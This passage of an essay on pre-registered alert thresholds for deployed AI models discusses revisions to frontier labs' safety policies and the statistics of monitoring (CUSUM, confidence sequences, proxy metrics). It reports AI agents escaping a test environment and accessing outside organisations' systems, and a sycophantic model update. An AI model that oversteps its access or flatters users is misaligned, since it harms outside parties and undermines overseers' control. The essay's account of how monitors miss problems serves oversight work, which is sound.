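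Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, changed much more. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the new one dropped that. It also turned some future safeguards, such as protecting weights from state-level attackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic gives three main reasons:

- The capability levels proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that it was high, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
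- The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and away from regulation.
- One company acting alone might find the higher safeguards impossible to put in place.

Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's removal of one threshold bears closely on the second premise. The old policy had a threshold for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's log (2026), the company judged on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a single, more distant one, for a model that could compress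 two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used this definition for the higher of its two thresholds for automated research.

Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the model had not officially crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 of the company's policy also introduced regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new version at first but later accepted much of it. They point out that existing safeguards stayed in place and that the old policy had an escape clause. The clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

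Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months. Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 3.2, for instance, authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside Anthropic's board, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports.

Other developers besides Anthropic have revised their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the main analysis, and some of the changes lowered their scores.

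| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to having outside experts test its safeguards | "May" give outside experts unredacted versions of publications |
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research gives an example of twice the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold refers to "historical rates", with no figure |
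| Google DeepMind | Safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models | Safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils as reviewers | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

The review found no clear justification for these changes, but it credits Anthropic with explaining version 3.0 at length. Two companies are a small sample, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a firm might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. Some revisions may also have corrected poorly set standards.

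These cases show that companies rewrite standards that are about to become expensive to meet, usually with a plausible reason. They can't show whether anyone was fooling themselves, so they support the first half of the second premise better than the second half.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A rule can also leave open when a response ends. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume.

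On 7 August, Axios reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much evidence would be enough or which tests would provide it.

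OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It calls them "higher bars" for the training environment but gives no figures.

Critics had already argued that OpenAI should publish its criteria for resuming before it needed them. The company's framework called for halting development of a model with critical capabilities until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. The critics considered this circular because nobody outside the company knew what would meet the standard. They had in mind a precedent from earlier in the summer, when OpenAI restored limited internal access to another model after replaying some of its past misbehaviour and finding that new monitoring caught considerably more of it. OpenAI had not published a pass mark for that test.

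OpenAI could reply that it learned what needed fixing during the pause, so a list written in June would have missed much of it. Publishing exact security requirements might also help attackers. Still, in August the company could have named the tests, a minimum result and the person who would decide, then added tests as it learned more.

The pauses are some evidence against the second premise. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, at considerable expense, although no published threshold required it to. People with discretion sometimes use it to be more careful. But discretion also makes such decisions hard to assess. Anthropic had found four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless said its guardrails prevented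 the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but neither had published a trigger in advance, so outsiders have no standard to check them against.

OpenAI's new monitoring has a more definite rule. When the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The teams still use their judgement, but the default is to pause if they are unsure or run out of time.

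### What a fixed and dated rule changes

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move beyond a level they set in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this example to explain why timing matters, since the exchange wrote the rule "when everyone was calm" and nobody has to decide in a panic. This is the stronger form of the third premise, in which the halt is automatic and leaves no choice to make.

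Most registered rules are weaker than that, since the people who wrote them can still ignore or rewrite them. The argument for registering these rules is only that it makes departures visible. For example, Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company reported finishing one set three days late. If the policy had said "regularly", there would have been no breach to report. The company then extended the interval to six months and publicly explained that the shorter one led to rushed work, so readers can judge the change for themselves.

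Medical trials give a better idea of how often researchers depart from a registered plan without saying so. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials. Only 147 were properly registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. They could assess the effect of the discrepancy in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

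The problem persisted ten years later. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against their registered plans. The team found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58 trials (87%). On average, a trial reported about five undeclared new outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

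Psychologists did little better when they first took up pre-registration. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The deviations were usually in the sample size, the grounds for excluding data and the statistical analysis. The clinic's staff would face much the same choices.

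Outsiders could find these departures only because the plans were on file. But someone had to make the comparison by hand, often years later, and some journals would not publish the result.

Filing a plan alone seems to affect results much less than filing it with someone who reviews it and has some power over what happens next. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined psychology papers that journals had accepted on the basis of their plans, before any results existed. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 such papers and 96% of 152 ordinary ones, though some of that gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found no lower share of positive results among the registered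 studies.

A registered alert rule is easier to check than a research plan. Somebody has to compare a clinical trial's plan with the published paper by hand, whereas software can compare the clinic's running rule with the registered version every evening and report any difference. The software can't check whether the nurses have become more lenient about what counts as an error.

### Does the discretion just move?

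That last problem raises a serious objection, which is that a fixed threshold may only move discretion to how people define and measure its trigger. Anthropic had written thresholds but still could not say whether some models had passed them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on what counts as a likely violation and what counts as conclusive proof that a flag is false.

Even a careful definition can be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or merely doubling researchers' productivity, which a model might do much sooner. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement.

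Part of the answer is that the wording in this episode was public, so readers found the gap and the company closed it with a dated explanation. If the definition had stayed inside the company, someone might have discovered the ambiguity only when a model met one reading and not the other, which is the worst time to choose between them.

In February, the clinic's manager does not know whether a strict definition of "wrongly sorted" will help or embarrass her in May. Once she has May's data, she can see exactly which two messages to leave out. Fixing the definition in February therefore makes it much harder for her to choose one that gives the answer she wants, although she could still pick a lax definition that will suit her in nearly any month.

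The daily measurement still leaves some discretion, which the clinic limits by having nurses label messages without seeing the model's answer. The nurses will still make mistakes, but they can't easily favour the model. This works because sorting a message is a small, repeated judgement that two people can make separately. Deciding whether a model could fully replace a junior researcher is one large judgement, which Anthropic's own staff found uncomfortably subjective. A written rule for a trigger like that may do little more than record who has to decide and by when. The third premise is therefore stronger for most alert thresholds than for capability thresholds, and the problems with capability thresholds make the case against alert thresholds look somewhat stronger than it is.

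### Failures that nobody foresaw

A rule written in advance covers only the problems its writers anticipated. No rule based on falling user ratings would have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and a monitor for medical errors won't detect a model that starts leaking patients' names. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring the tests it had specified in advance, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks", according to its change log. It asked instead for a reasoned case that a model was far from each threshold. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed are weakest on commitments to look for unknown risks. Nine score zero on this measure, and the other three score no more than 10%.

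The best reply is that a registered rule can require a minimum response without ruling out further action. The clinic's entry specifies when nurses must start reading every message, but the duty manager can still tell them to start on a day with three errors if one of those errors frightened her. Anthropic made the equivalent point explicit in version 3.1 of its policy, which says that the company remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.

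This reply covers what people are allowed to do but not what they notice. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A team that concentrates on registered metrics may be less likely to notice oddities. An organisation that registers alert rules therefore also needs to set aside time for people to look regularly at raw outputs without a metric in mind.

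### Thresholds that become targets

Once a number has consequences, people start to manage it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Anthropic's three-month deadline had a similar but milder effect, pushing teams towards frequent evaluations when they would have preferred to make the tests more thorough.

The same could happen to the clinic's count. Suppose that in 200 messages the model misses four urgent ones and wrongly marks six routine ones as urgent, for a total of ten errors. An engineer could adjust the model to mark fewer messages as urgent, so that it misses six urgent messages but wrongly marks only one routine one. The count would drop to seven, below the threshold, even though the model would miss 50% more urgent messages.

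One remedy is a second rule that counts only missed urgent messages. Another is to keep the engineers who tune the model away from the sampling and labelling. But the pressure comes from the consequences attached to the number, and would exist even if the rule were not registered. If the threshold were not fixed, staff could avoid an alert even more easily by raising it. The clinic's entry also requires a new version of the rule for each new release of the model, so there would at least be a dated record of a change when the count improved.

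### False confidence

Under the clinic's rule, a week without an alert gives the manager very little evidence that the model is working well, though people may treat it as proof. Such a week is nearly certain when the model is working normally, but if the true error rate doubled to 4%, there would still be about a 77% chance of no alert in the next seven days.

Published commitments can mislead in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down and caution that good documents may not reflect good practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the authority to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it.

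But calculating the 77% was possible only because the clinic had fixed its threshold, sample and persistence window. A promise to "monitor quality closely" would invite the same confidence, but nobody could test whether it was justified. A register entry could include the figure for how often the rule would miss a doubling of errors in a week. Staff could also occasionally feed the monitor a batch of known errors and see whether the alert fires.

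### When the response costs too much to promise

The fourth premise depends a good deal on what an alert obliges people to do. Flexibility is most useful when circumstances change how burdensome the response is, and Anthropic says this happened to it. It had hoped that other companies and governments would have joined in by the time the most demanding safeguards were required, but they had not, so keeping the commitment would have meant stopping alone.

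Williams and Freund think a company in this position does better to admit its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. But they acknowledge that a promised pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and that a report that risk is unacceptably high will not cause the same alarm if the company goes ahead anyway.

The clinic can commit to a rule much more easily, because its response takes about eleven hours of nursing a day and ends when the counts come down. If an alert turns out to be false, the clinic has wasted some time and harmed nobody. It can therefore fix the rule in advance and allow only a named person to depart from it, with reasons. An organisation whose only registered response is to shut down its main product should expect to rewrite the rule when an alert occurs. It would do better to register a smaller response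 that it will carry out, such as restoring human review or halting one feature, and leave the shutdown decision to people.

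## Choosing the threshold and the persistence window

An organisation can work out the threshold and the persistence window from two decisions: how many false alerts a year its staff will accept, and how long it can let a real problem continue. At the clinic, a false alert takes up about eleven hours of nursing time a day until it clears, while a late alert leaves urgent messages unread. The clinic's rule triggers an alert after more than 8 errors in 200 on three successive days. This determines both how often false alerts occur and how long a real problem continues, whether or not anybody has calculated them.

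### How often the rule fires by chance

If the model sorts 2% of messages wrongly and the errors are independent, the number of errors X in a day's sample follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k)

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k messages out of 200. The probabilities of 0 to 8 errors sum to 0.9798, so the count exceeds 8 on 2.02% of days. A rule that fired after a single such day would produce about 7 false alerts a year (365 × 0.0202).

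Under the three-day rule, an alert requires a normal day followed by three crossings in a row. If the days are independent, the chance of such a run starting on any given day is 0.98 × 0.0202³, or about 8 in a million. That comes to 0.003 false alerts a year, or one every 340 years.

That figure depends heavily on the days being independent, and bad days often come together. A flu outbreak can bring a fortnight of hard messages, or a strict nurse may do the labelling all week. Suppose the count still exceeds 8 on 2% of days, but each crossing is followed by another with probability 0.6. The calculation then runs as follows:

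1. There are still 7.4 crossings a year.
2. Four in ten of them end a run, so there are 7.4 × 0.4 = 2.9 separate runs.
3. A run reaches a third day with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
4. That gives 2.9 × 0.36, or about one false alert a year.

False alerts are about 360 times as common, even though the model, the threshold and the share of bad days are unchanged. The clinic would struggle to measure the 0.6 directly, because a normal year has only about seven crossings. It could instead check whether high counts of any size tend to follow one another.

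Overlapping data have a similar effect. If each daily check uses a ten-day average, successive checks share nine of their ten days. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) require a ten-observation average to cross the threshold three times in a row. They calculate that the three crossings together carry about as much evidence as 11 independent observations, not 30.

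A one-day rule could also fire more often than the expected 7 times a year. If the model's error rate is 1% on half of days and 3% on the other half, the average is still 2%, but the count exceeds 8 on about 27 days a year. The 2% baseline is also an estimate. The clinic took it from 6,200 messages that staff checked in January, and a sample that size could easily have come from a true rate of 2.3%. At that rate the rule would fire about 16 times a year.

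### How long a real problem lasts

If the true error rate rises to about 4.3%, the count exceeds 8 on half of all days, so a one-day rule fires after two days on average.

The wait for a run of crossings is longer because a day without one resets the run. To get two crossings in a row, the clinic must first wait for one (2 days on average) and then see another the next day, which happens half the time. The mean wait is (2 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 6 days. For three in a row, it is (6 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 14 days. In general, if the count crosses the threshold on a share q of days, the mean wait for three crossings in a row is 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³.

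| True error rate | Days with more than 8 errors | Mean wait, one-day rule | Mean wait, three-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 2% | 50 days | 340 years |
| 3% | 15% | 7 days | 350 days |
| 4% | 41% | 2.5 days | 23 days |
| 4.3% | 50% | 2 days | 14 days |
| 5% | 67% | 1.5 days | 7 days |
| 6% | 85% | 1.2 days | 4 days |

The three-day rule works well when the error rate triples but poorly when it rises by half. A clinic that considers a 3% error rate unacceptable should not use it, since the model could run at that rate for a year before anyone was alerted.

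Other rules use the same daily counts better. The next table compares five of them, counting each run of bad days as one alert.

| Rule | False alerts a year, independent days | False alerts a year, if a crossing is followed by another with probability 0.6 | Mean wait after errors double to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 8, one day | 7 | 3 | 2.5 days |
| More than 10, one day | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 days |
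| More than 7, two days | 0.8 | 4 | 5.1 days |
| More than 6, three days | 0.4 | 6 | 6.6 days |
| More than 8, three days | 0.003 | 1 | 23 days |

If days are independent, the clinic's rule is a poor choice. It almost never gives a false alert, but each of the three rules above it would detect a doubling of errors in about a week or less and still average under one false alert a year. If bad days cluster, the two rules with lower thresholds and longer windows give too many false alerts, while "more than 10 on one day" remains acceptable. A clinic that doesn't know how its bad days cluster is therefore safer raising the threshold than lengthening the persistence window. The window is more useful for preventing alerts caused by one-day problems unrelated to the model, such as a batch of careless labels.

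No choice of threshold makes up for too little data. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gives a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a check on n independent answers can detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α × σ₀ + z_β × σ₁) / √n

Here α is the probability of a false alert, and β is the probability of detecting the drop. The z values are the matching points on the normal curve, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. With 200 messages, a 2% chance of a false alert and an 80% chance of detection, the clinic can only detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 5.4% in one day. If it checked once a week instead, using all 1,400 messages, it could detect a rise to about 3.2%, with about one false alert a year. A weekly rule for small changes and a daily rule for large ones would suit the clinic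 better than either alone.

### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when run once on a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. A monitor runs the test repeatedly, and each run is another chance for a false positive.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated a lender that checks a loan model every month for three years. Each month the lender calculates an ordinary 95% interval for a measure of the model's quality whose true value never changes. The interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at the last check, but it did so at all 36 checks in only 14% to 18% of the simulated runs. That is close to the 16% expected if the checks were independent (0.95³⁶). A lender that acted whenever the interval missed would therefore have had at least one false alert in 82% to 86% of runs.

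Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and repeatedly calculated a lower bound on that probability. They set the bound to fail 10% of the time, and it did when they checked once at a preset sample size. When they checked throughout a run of 1,000 tosses, the share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once quickly passed 10%. Because the running average fluctuates, a false alert is certain if the checks continue forever at a fixed significance level.

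The traditional fix is to divide the 5% among the checks, which works quite well when the number of checks is fixed. In Xu's simulations, dividing by 36 gave intervals about as narrow as those from more sophisticated methods. A deployed system has no fixed number of checks, so the team could instead give each check a smaller share than the last (half of the 5% at the first check, a quarter at the second, and so on), but later checks would then require overwhelming evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this also wastes information, because checks on mostly the same data tend to produce the same errors.

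### Bounds that hold at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to be right at every check simultaneously. Their method compares the deployed model with its own earlier performance and needs five quantities:

- R_S, the model's true error rate on data like those used to validate it. The method also works for other measures of error, provided they can't be infinitely large.
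- U_S, an upper bound on R_S, calculated once from labelled validation data. It is too low with probability at most δ_S.
- R_T(t), the true average error rate over the first t cases in deployment.
- L(t), a lower bound on R_T(t), recalculated as labels arrive. The probability that it is *ever* too high is at most δ_T.
- ε, the tolerance, which is the rise in errors that the operator decides in advance to accept.

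The alert fires at the first t for which

L(t) > U_S + ε

If the true rise never exceeds ε, the probability that this alert ever fires is at most δ = δ_S + δ_T, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it. As long as both bounds are correct, L(t) ≤ R_T(t) ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U_S + ε, so the alert condition can't be met. A false alert therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most δ.

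The method needs no assumption about how the data shift, and with the right kind of bound, the data can keep shifting while the monitor runs. The drawback of this generality is that R_T(t) is an average over the system's whole life, so it can respond slowly when errors rise. The guarantee covers false alerts but not how quickly the monitor detects a real problem. Suppose the clinic's model works normally for 300 days and then its error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average would not pass 3% for another 300 days.

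### Ville's inequality, or betting against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the error rate exceeds a limit ε at any time, not merely on average. (Their ε is the limit itself, not a tolerated rise.) They treat the test as a bet. A gambler starts with a balance of 1 and stakes part of it on the claim that the model is worse than the limit. After t cases the balance is

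M(t) = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ sets the size of the bet. The gambler may change λ from case to case but has to choose it before seeing the result.

With ε = 0.02 and λ still at 1, each error at the clinic multiplies the balance by 1.98 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.98. On a normal day, with four errors in 200 answers, the balance falls to 0.29 times its value at the start of the day. On a day with eight errors, it grows to 4.9 times that value.

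If the true error rate is 2% or less, the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, turns this into a limit on false alerts:

P(M(t) ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

With δ = 5%, the alert fires when the balance reaches 20. If a gambler who stops at 20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average takings would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. In this game, average takings cannot exceed the starting balance of 1.

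If the clinic's errors doubled on the day the bet began, and the model then made exactly eight a day, the balance would reach 4.9 on the first day and 24 on the second, so the alert would fire on day 2. But if the model had first run normally for 30 days, the balance would have shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶, and the alert would take 26 days at eight errors a day to fire. A test with a fixed starting date therefore takes longer to detect a problem the longer the model has run normally.

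### Average run length and the CUSUM chart

The usual remedy is to start a new bet every day and raise the alert when any bet reaches the threshold. With so many bets, one will eventually reach it by luck, so the clinic can no longer promise that it will probably never have a false alert. It can instead make a promise about the average run length, which is the mean time to a false alert. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden that this mean time is at least 1/δ.

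If the clinic will accept one false alert a year, it sets 1/δ to 365 days. Taking logarithms then turns the daily bets into an old tool of factory quality control, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart:

S(today) = S(yesterday) + errors today − 5.75, or zero if that is negative

The alert fires when S reaches 8.4, which is the logarithm of 365 converted to a number of errors. The 5.75 is the number of errors in 200 at which the bet breaks even. The duty manager could keep this chart by hand.

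With four errors a day, S stays at zero. With eight a day, it rises by 2.25 daily and the alert fires on day 4. A single day with 15 errors fires it at once. In the earlier eleven-day series for the clinic's rule, where the first counts were 5, 9 and 11, S goes from 0 to 3.25 to 8.5 and the alert fires on day 3, four days before the three-day rule. A count of exactly 8 would reset a persistence window, but here it adds to the evidence from earlier days.

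The chart is faster partly because it uses a false-alert budget, of which the three-day rule uses almost none. Like the three-day rule, it is weak when bad days cluster, because its guarantee assumes that the chance of an error never exceeds 2%, whatever happened the day before. A fortnight of flu messages with a 3% chance of error would break that assumption.

Two tests can have the same threshold but different guarantees, which are easy to confuse. Xu's main slope test, which starts once and has a threshold of 20, has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alert. A restarted version with the same threshold has an average run length of at least 20 months before a false alert. The restarted version gave an alert in about half of simulated 144-month runs in which the model was exactly at the limit of what Xu would tolerate. Both tests met their guarantees, but a register entry that recorded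 only "threshold 20" would not show which guarantee the organisation had given.

### What is lost when the numbers come later

All these guarantees apply to a procedure fixed before the data arrived. If someone later changes the threshold or the persistence window, the resulting problem depends on which one they change and in which direction.

Lowering the threshold after seeing the data breaks the limit on false alerts. Suppose a gambler's balance peaks at 12 and an engineer then lowers the threshold from 20 to 12. If the threshold had been 12 from the start, the chance of ever raising a false alert would have been at most one in twelve. But this engineer would presumably have lowered it to 9 if the balance had peaked at 9, so her procedure's chance of a false alert could be almost anything.

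Raising the threshold doesn't break the limit on false alerts, because a higher threshold never produces more alerts. A manager under pressure is likely to want this change, but it makes real problems take longer to detect than promised. If she raises the clinic's threshold from 8 to 12 and keeps the three-day window, the mean wait for an alert after errors double rises from 23 days to more than 13 years. An organisation that registers only its false-alert rate is therefore free to make the more dangerous change. It should also register the size of problem it means to detect and the expected wait for an alert.

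With the bounds of Podkopaev and Ramdas, a team that picks the tolerance ε after looking at the data can still claim, with confidence 1 − δ, that errors have risen by more than ε, because when the two bounds are right, they are right for every ε at once. But it can no longer claim that a system which stayed within the original tolerance had at most a δ chance of setting off an alert. If the clinic first accepts a rise of two points and later cuts this to half a point because the figures look bad, it may get an alert about a real rise that it had earlier judged harmless.

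Picking the best-looking of several tests is riskier. Timans and colleagues monitor many possible cut-offs for a model's decisions in parallel, such as how strange an input must be before the model flags it. They warn that their guarantee holds over time for each cut-off separately, but not for someone who keeps switching to whichever cut-off currently looks safe. With 20 cut-offs, each with a 5% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one false alert could in principle be as high as 100%. Choosing a threshold on trial data is less risky, but Qian and colleagues note that their error bounds don't by themselves guarantee a preset alert rate for a threshold chosen that way.

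In a real example, Xu registered the windows, tolerance and hypotheses before downloading the loan-level data, and the registered test was the restarted one. Xu named the fixed-start test as the main one only after seeing the outcomes. On the six sets of predictions used for development, the restarted test fired for three and the fixed-start test for one. Xu discloses the switch in a table of registered criteria and results, and there are reasonable arguments for preferring a 5% limit to an average run length. But the 5% limit applies to the fixed-start test alone and doesn't account for the choice between the two tests.

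### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Drift is often harmless, so choosing a threshold includes choosing which measurement to apply it to. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small image model on handwritten digits, distorted the images in several ways, and set an alert for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Shifting the digits sideways looks like the mildest distortion to a human, but it was the only one that consistently did serious harm. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. A test for changed inputs could reasonably have raised an alert at every level, but only the thickest fog consistently degraded the model.

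In credit risk, harmless changes can be very large. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers refinance and repay their loans early, so a model that predicts early repayment gets the total wrong, though it may still rank borrowers as well as before. Xu separates a change in the total from a loss of ranking ability by taking each month's number of repayments as given and testing only which loans were repaid. The test uses the calibration slope, which measures how strongly the model's scores are associated with actual repayments. Before monitoring began, the slope was 0.759. Xu took the lower end of its 95% interval, subtracted a tolerance of 0.10, and set the alert boundary at 0.646.

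The data cover 1.3 million American mortgages from 1999 to 2025. Xu held back the data from January 2016 to August 2025 and ran two models on them, one retrained every January and one frozen in 2015. The alert on the overall level fired for both in January 2018. The fixed-start slope alert fired for neither, which suggests that the lender needed to correct its totals rather than replace the model. But a third rule, designed to detect any change in the slope, not just a fall below the boundary, signaled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018.

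This precision makes detection slower. In simulations where the slope fell well below the boundary, Xu's restarted slope test took a median of 45 months to fire, compared with 16 months for a CUSUM chart of the scores. But the CUSUM chart also fired in about 81% of simulations in which only the overall level had changed. Xu had registered the hope that the new test would take at most half as long as the best existing method, and reports that it did not. A lender for whom responding to an alert costs little might reasonably prefer the quicker chart despite its false alerts.

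### Late labels and proxy metrics

Everything so far assumes the clinic knows by the evening which messages the model got wrong. If it had to wait 30 days to see who fell ill, the mean wait for an alert at a 4.3% error rate would be 44 days instead of 14, and no statistical method could shorten that 30-day delay.

Partial labels can mislead as well. A bank hears about some frauds within days, when customers complain, but can't be sure that a transaction was honest until much later. An error rate based on the labels received so far will drift as more arrive, so the rule should state how old a case must be before it counts toward the rate.

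While they wait for labels, organisations often monitor a proxy, a quantity they can measure at once and hope is related to accuracy. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested such proxies on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the labels. The proxies, which included changes in the model's inputs and scores, together detected the drift every time the inputs had changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and fraud had changed. Fraudsters who imitate honest customers produce this second kind of drift. Tuning the monitor would not help, because without labels it cannot detect a change that leaves the data looking the same.

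Proxies can also trigger alerts too easily. The Population Stability Index, common in banking, measures how far a distribution has moved from a reference. By convention, a value above 0.2 counts as significant, but Solozobov notes that such rules of thumb have no known error rates. In one set of Xu's simulations, the spread of scores rose and fell over the years while the calibration slope stayed constant and within tolerance. The index still triggered an alert at its usual threshold in every run.

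Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tackle a harder version of the problem. Some models keep adjusting themselves in use, without labels, to fit whatever data arrive. This can extend a model's useful life, but it can also make the model collapse to almost zero accuracy without any outward sign. The monitor flags each answer on which the model's confidence is low. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of wrong answers is then at least

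(share of answers flagged now) − (share flagged in validation although the model was right)

If 3% of the clinic's messages were needlessly flagged in validation and 10% are flagged now, at least about 7% of the answers are wrong. The team computes a confidence sequence for this figure and raises an alert when it exceeds the original error rate plus a tolerance. They report that the monitor reliably detected excessive errors and raised no false alerts across a range of datasets, kinds of shift and adaptation methods.

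The inequality depends on the assumption that needless flags have not increased by more than the share of errors the flags miss. Nobody can check this assumption without labels. A new kind of message that lowers the model's confidence without causing errors could violate it and trigger a false alert. If the model starts making errors with high confidence, the assumption holds, but the calculated minimum falls far below the true error rate and the alert may never fire.

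The cut-off for "low confidence" also changes, because Schirmer and colleagues recalculate it from the same labelled data each time the model adjusts itself. An operator can still set such a rule in advance by registering the formula, the labelled data and the tolerance instead of a specific number.

Şenol found confident failure in conversations with language models. Three models, none of them recent, each answered questions over 100 turns about a budget, a stock of goods or something similar that kept changing. When the models had the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within about twenty turns. For GPT-4o-mini, the model with the fullest measurements, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, and logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has lost track of the stock can still reason coherently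 from the wrong figure and give consistent answers. An alert set to fire when answers became less stable would never have fired.

The decline also began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. Şenol detected smaller declines by pooling conversations. In simulations, a drop in accuracy had to be about 50 points to be detectable in one conversation of 100 turns, but only 10 points when 18 conversations were pooled. That calculation used the correct answers, though, so pooling makes a good metric more sensitive but doesn't correct a proxy that moves the wrong way.

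An organisation can test a proxy before relying on it by comparing it with labels from an earlier period when the model got worse. Şenol calculates that even after 12 trial runs with no false alert, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as 22% per run. By the same formula, the clinic would need 149 normal days without a threshold crossing to show that its daily false-alert rate is below 2%.

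### When the prediction changes the outcome

Labels can arrive on time and still mislead if staff acted on the prediction, which is how the hospital readmissions model's correct warnings came to look like mistakes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that trying to fix this by scoring a model only on patients who did not get extra treatment can cause false alerts.

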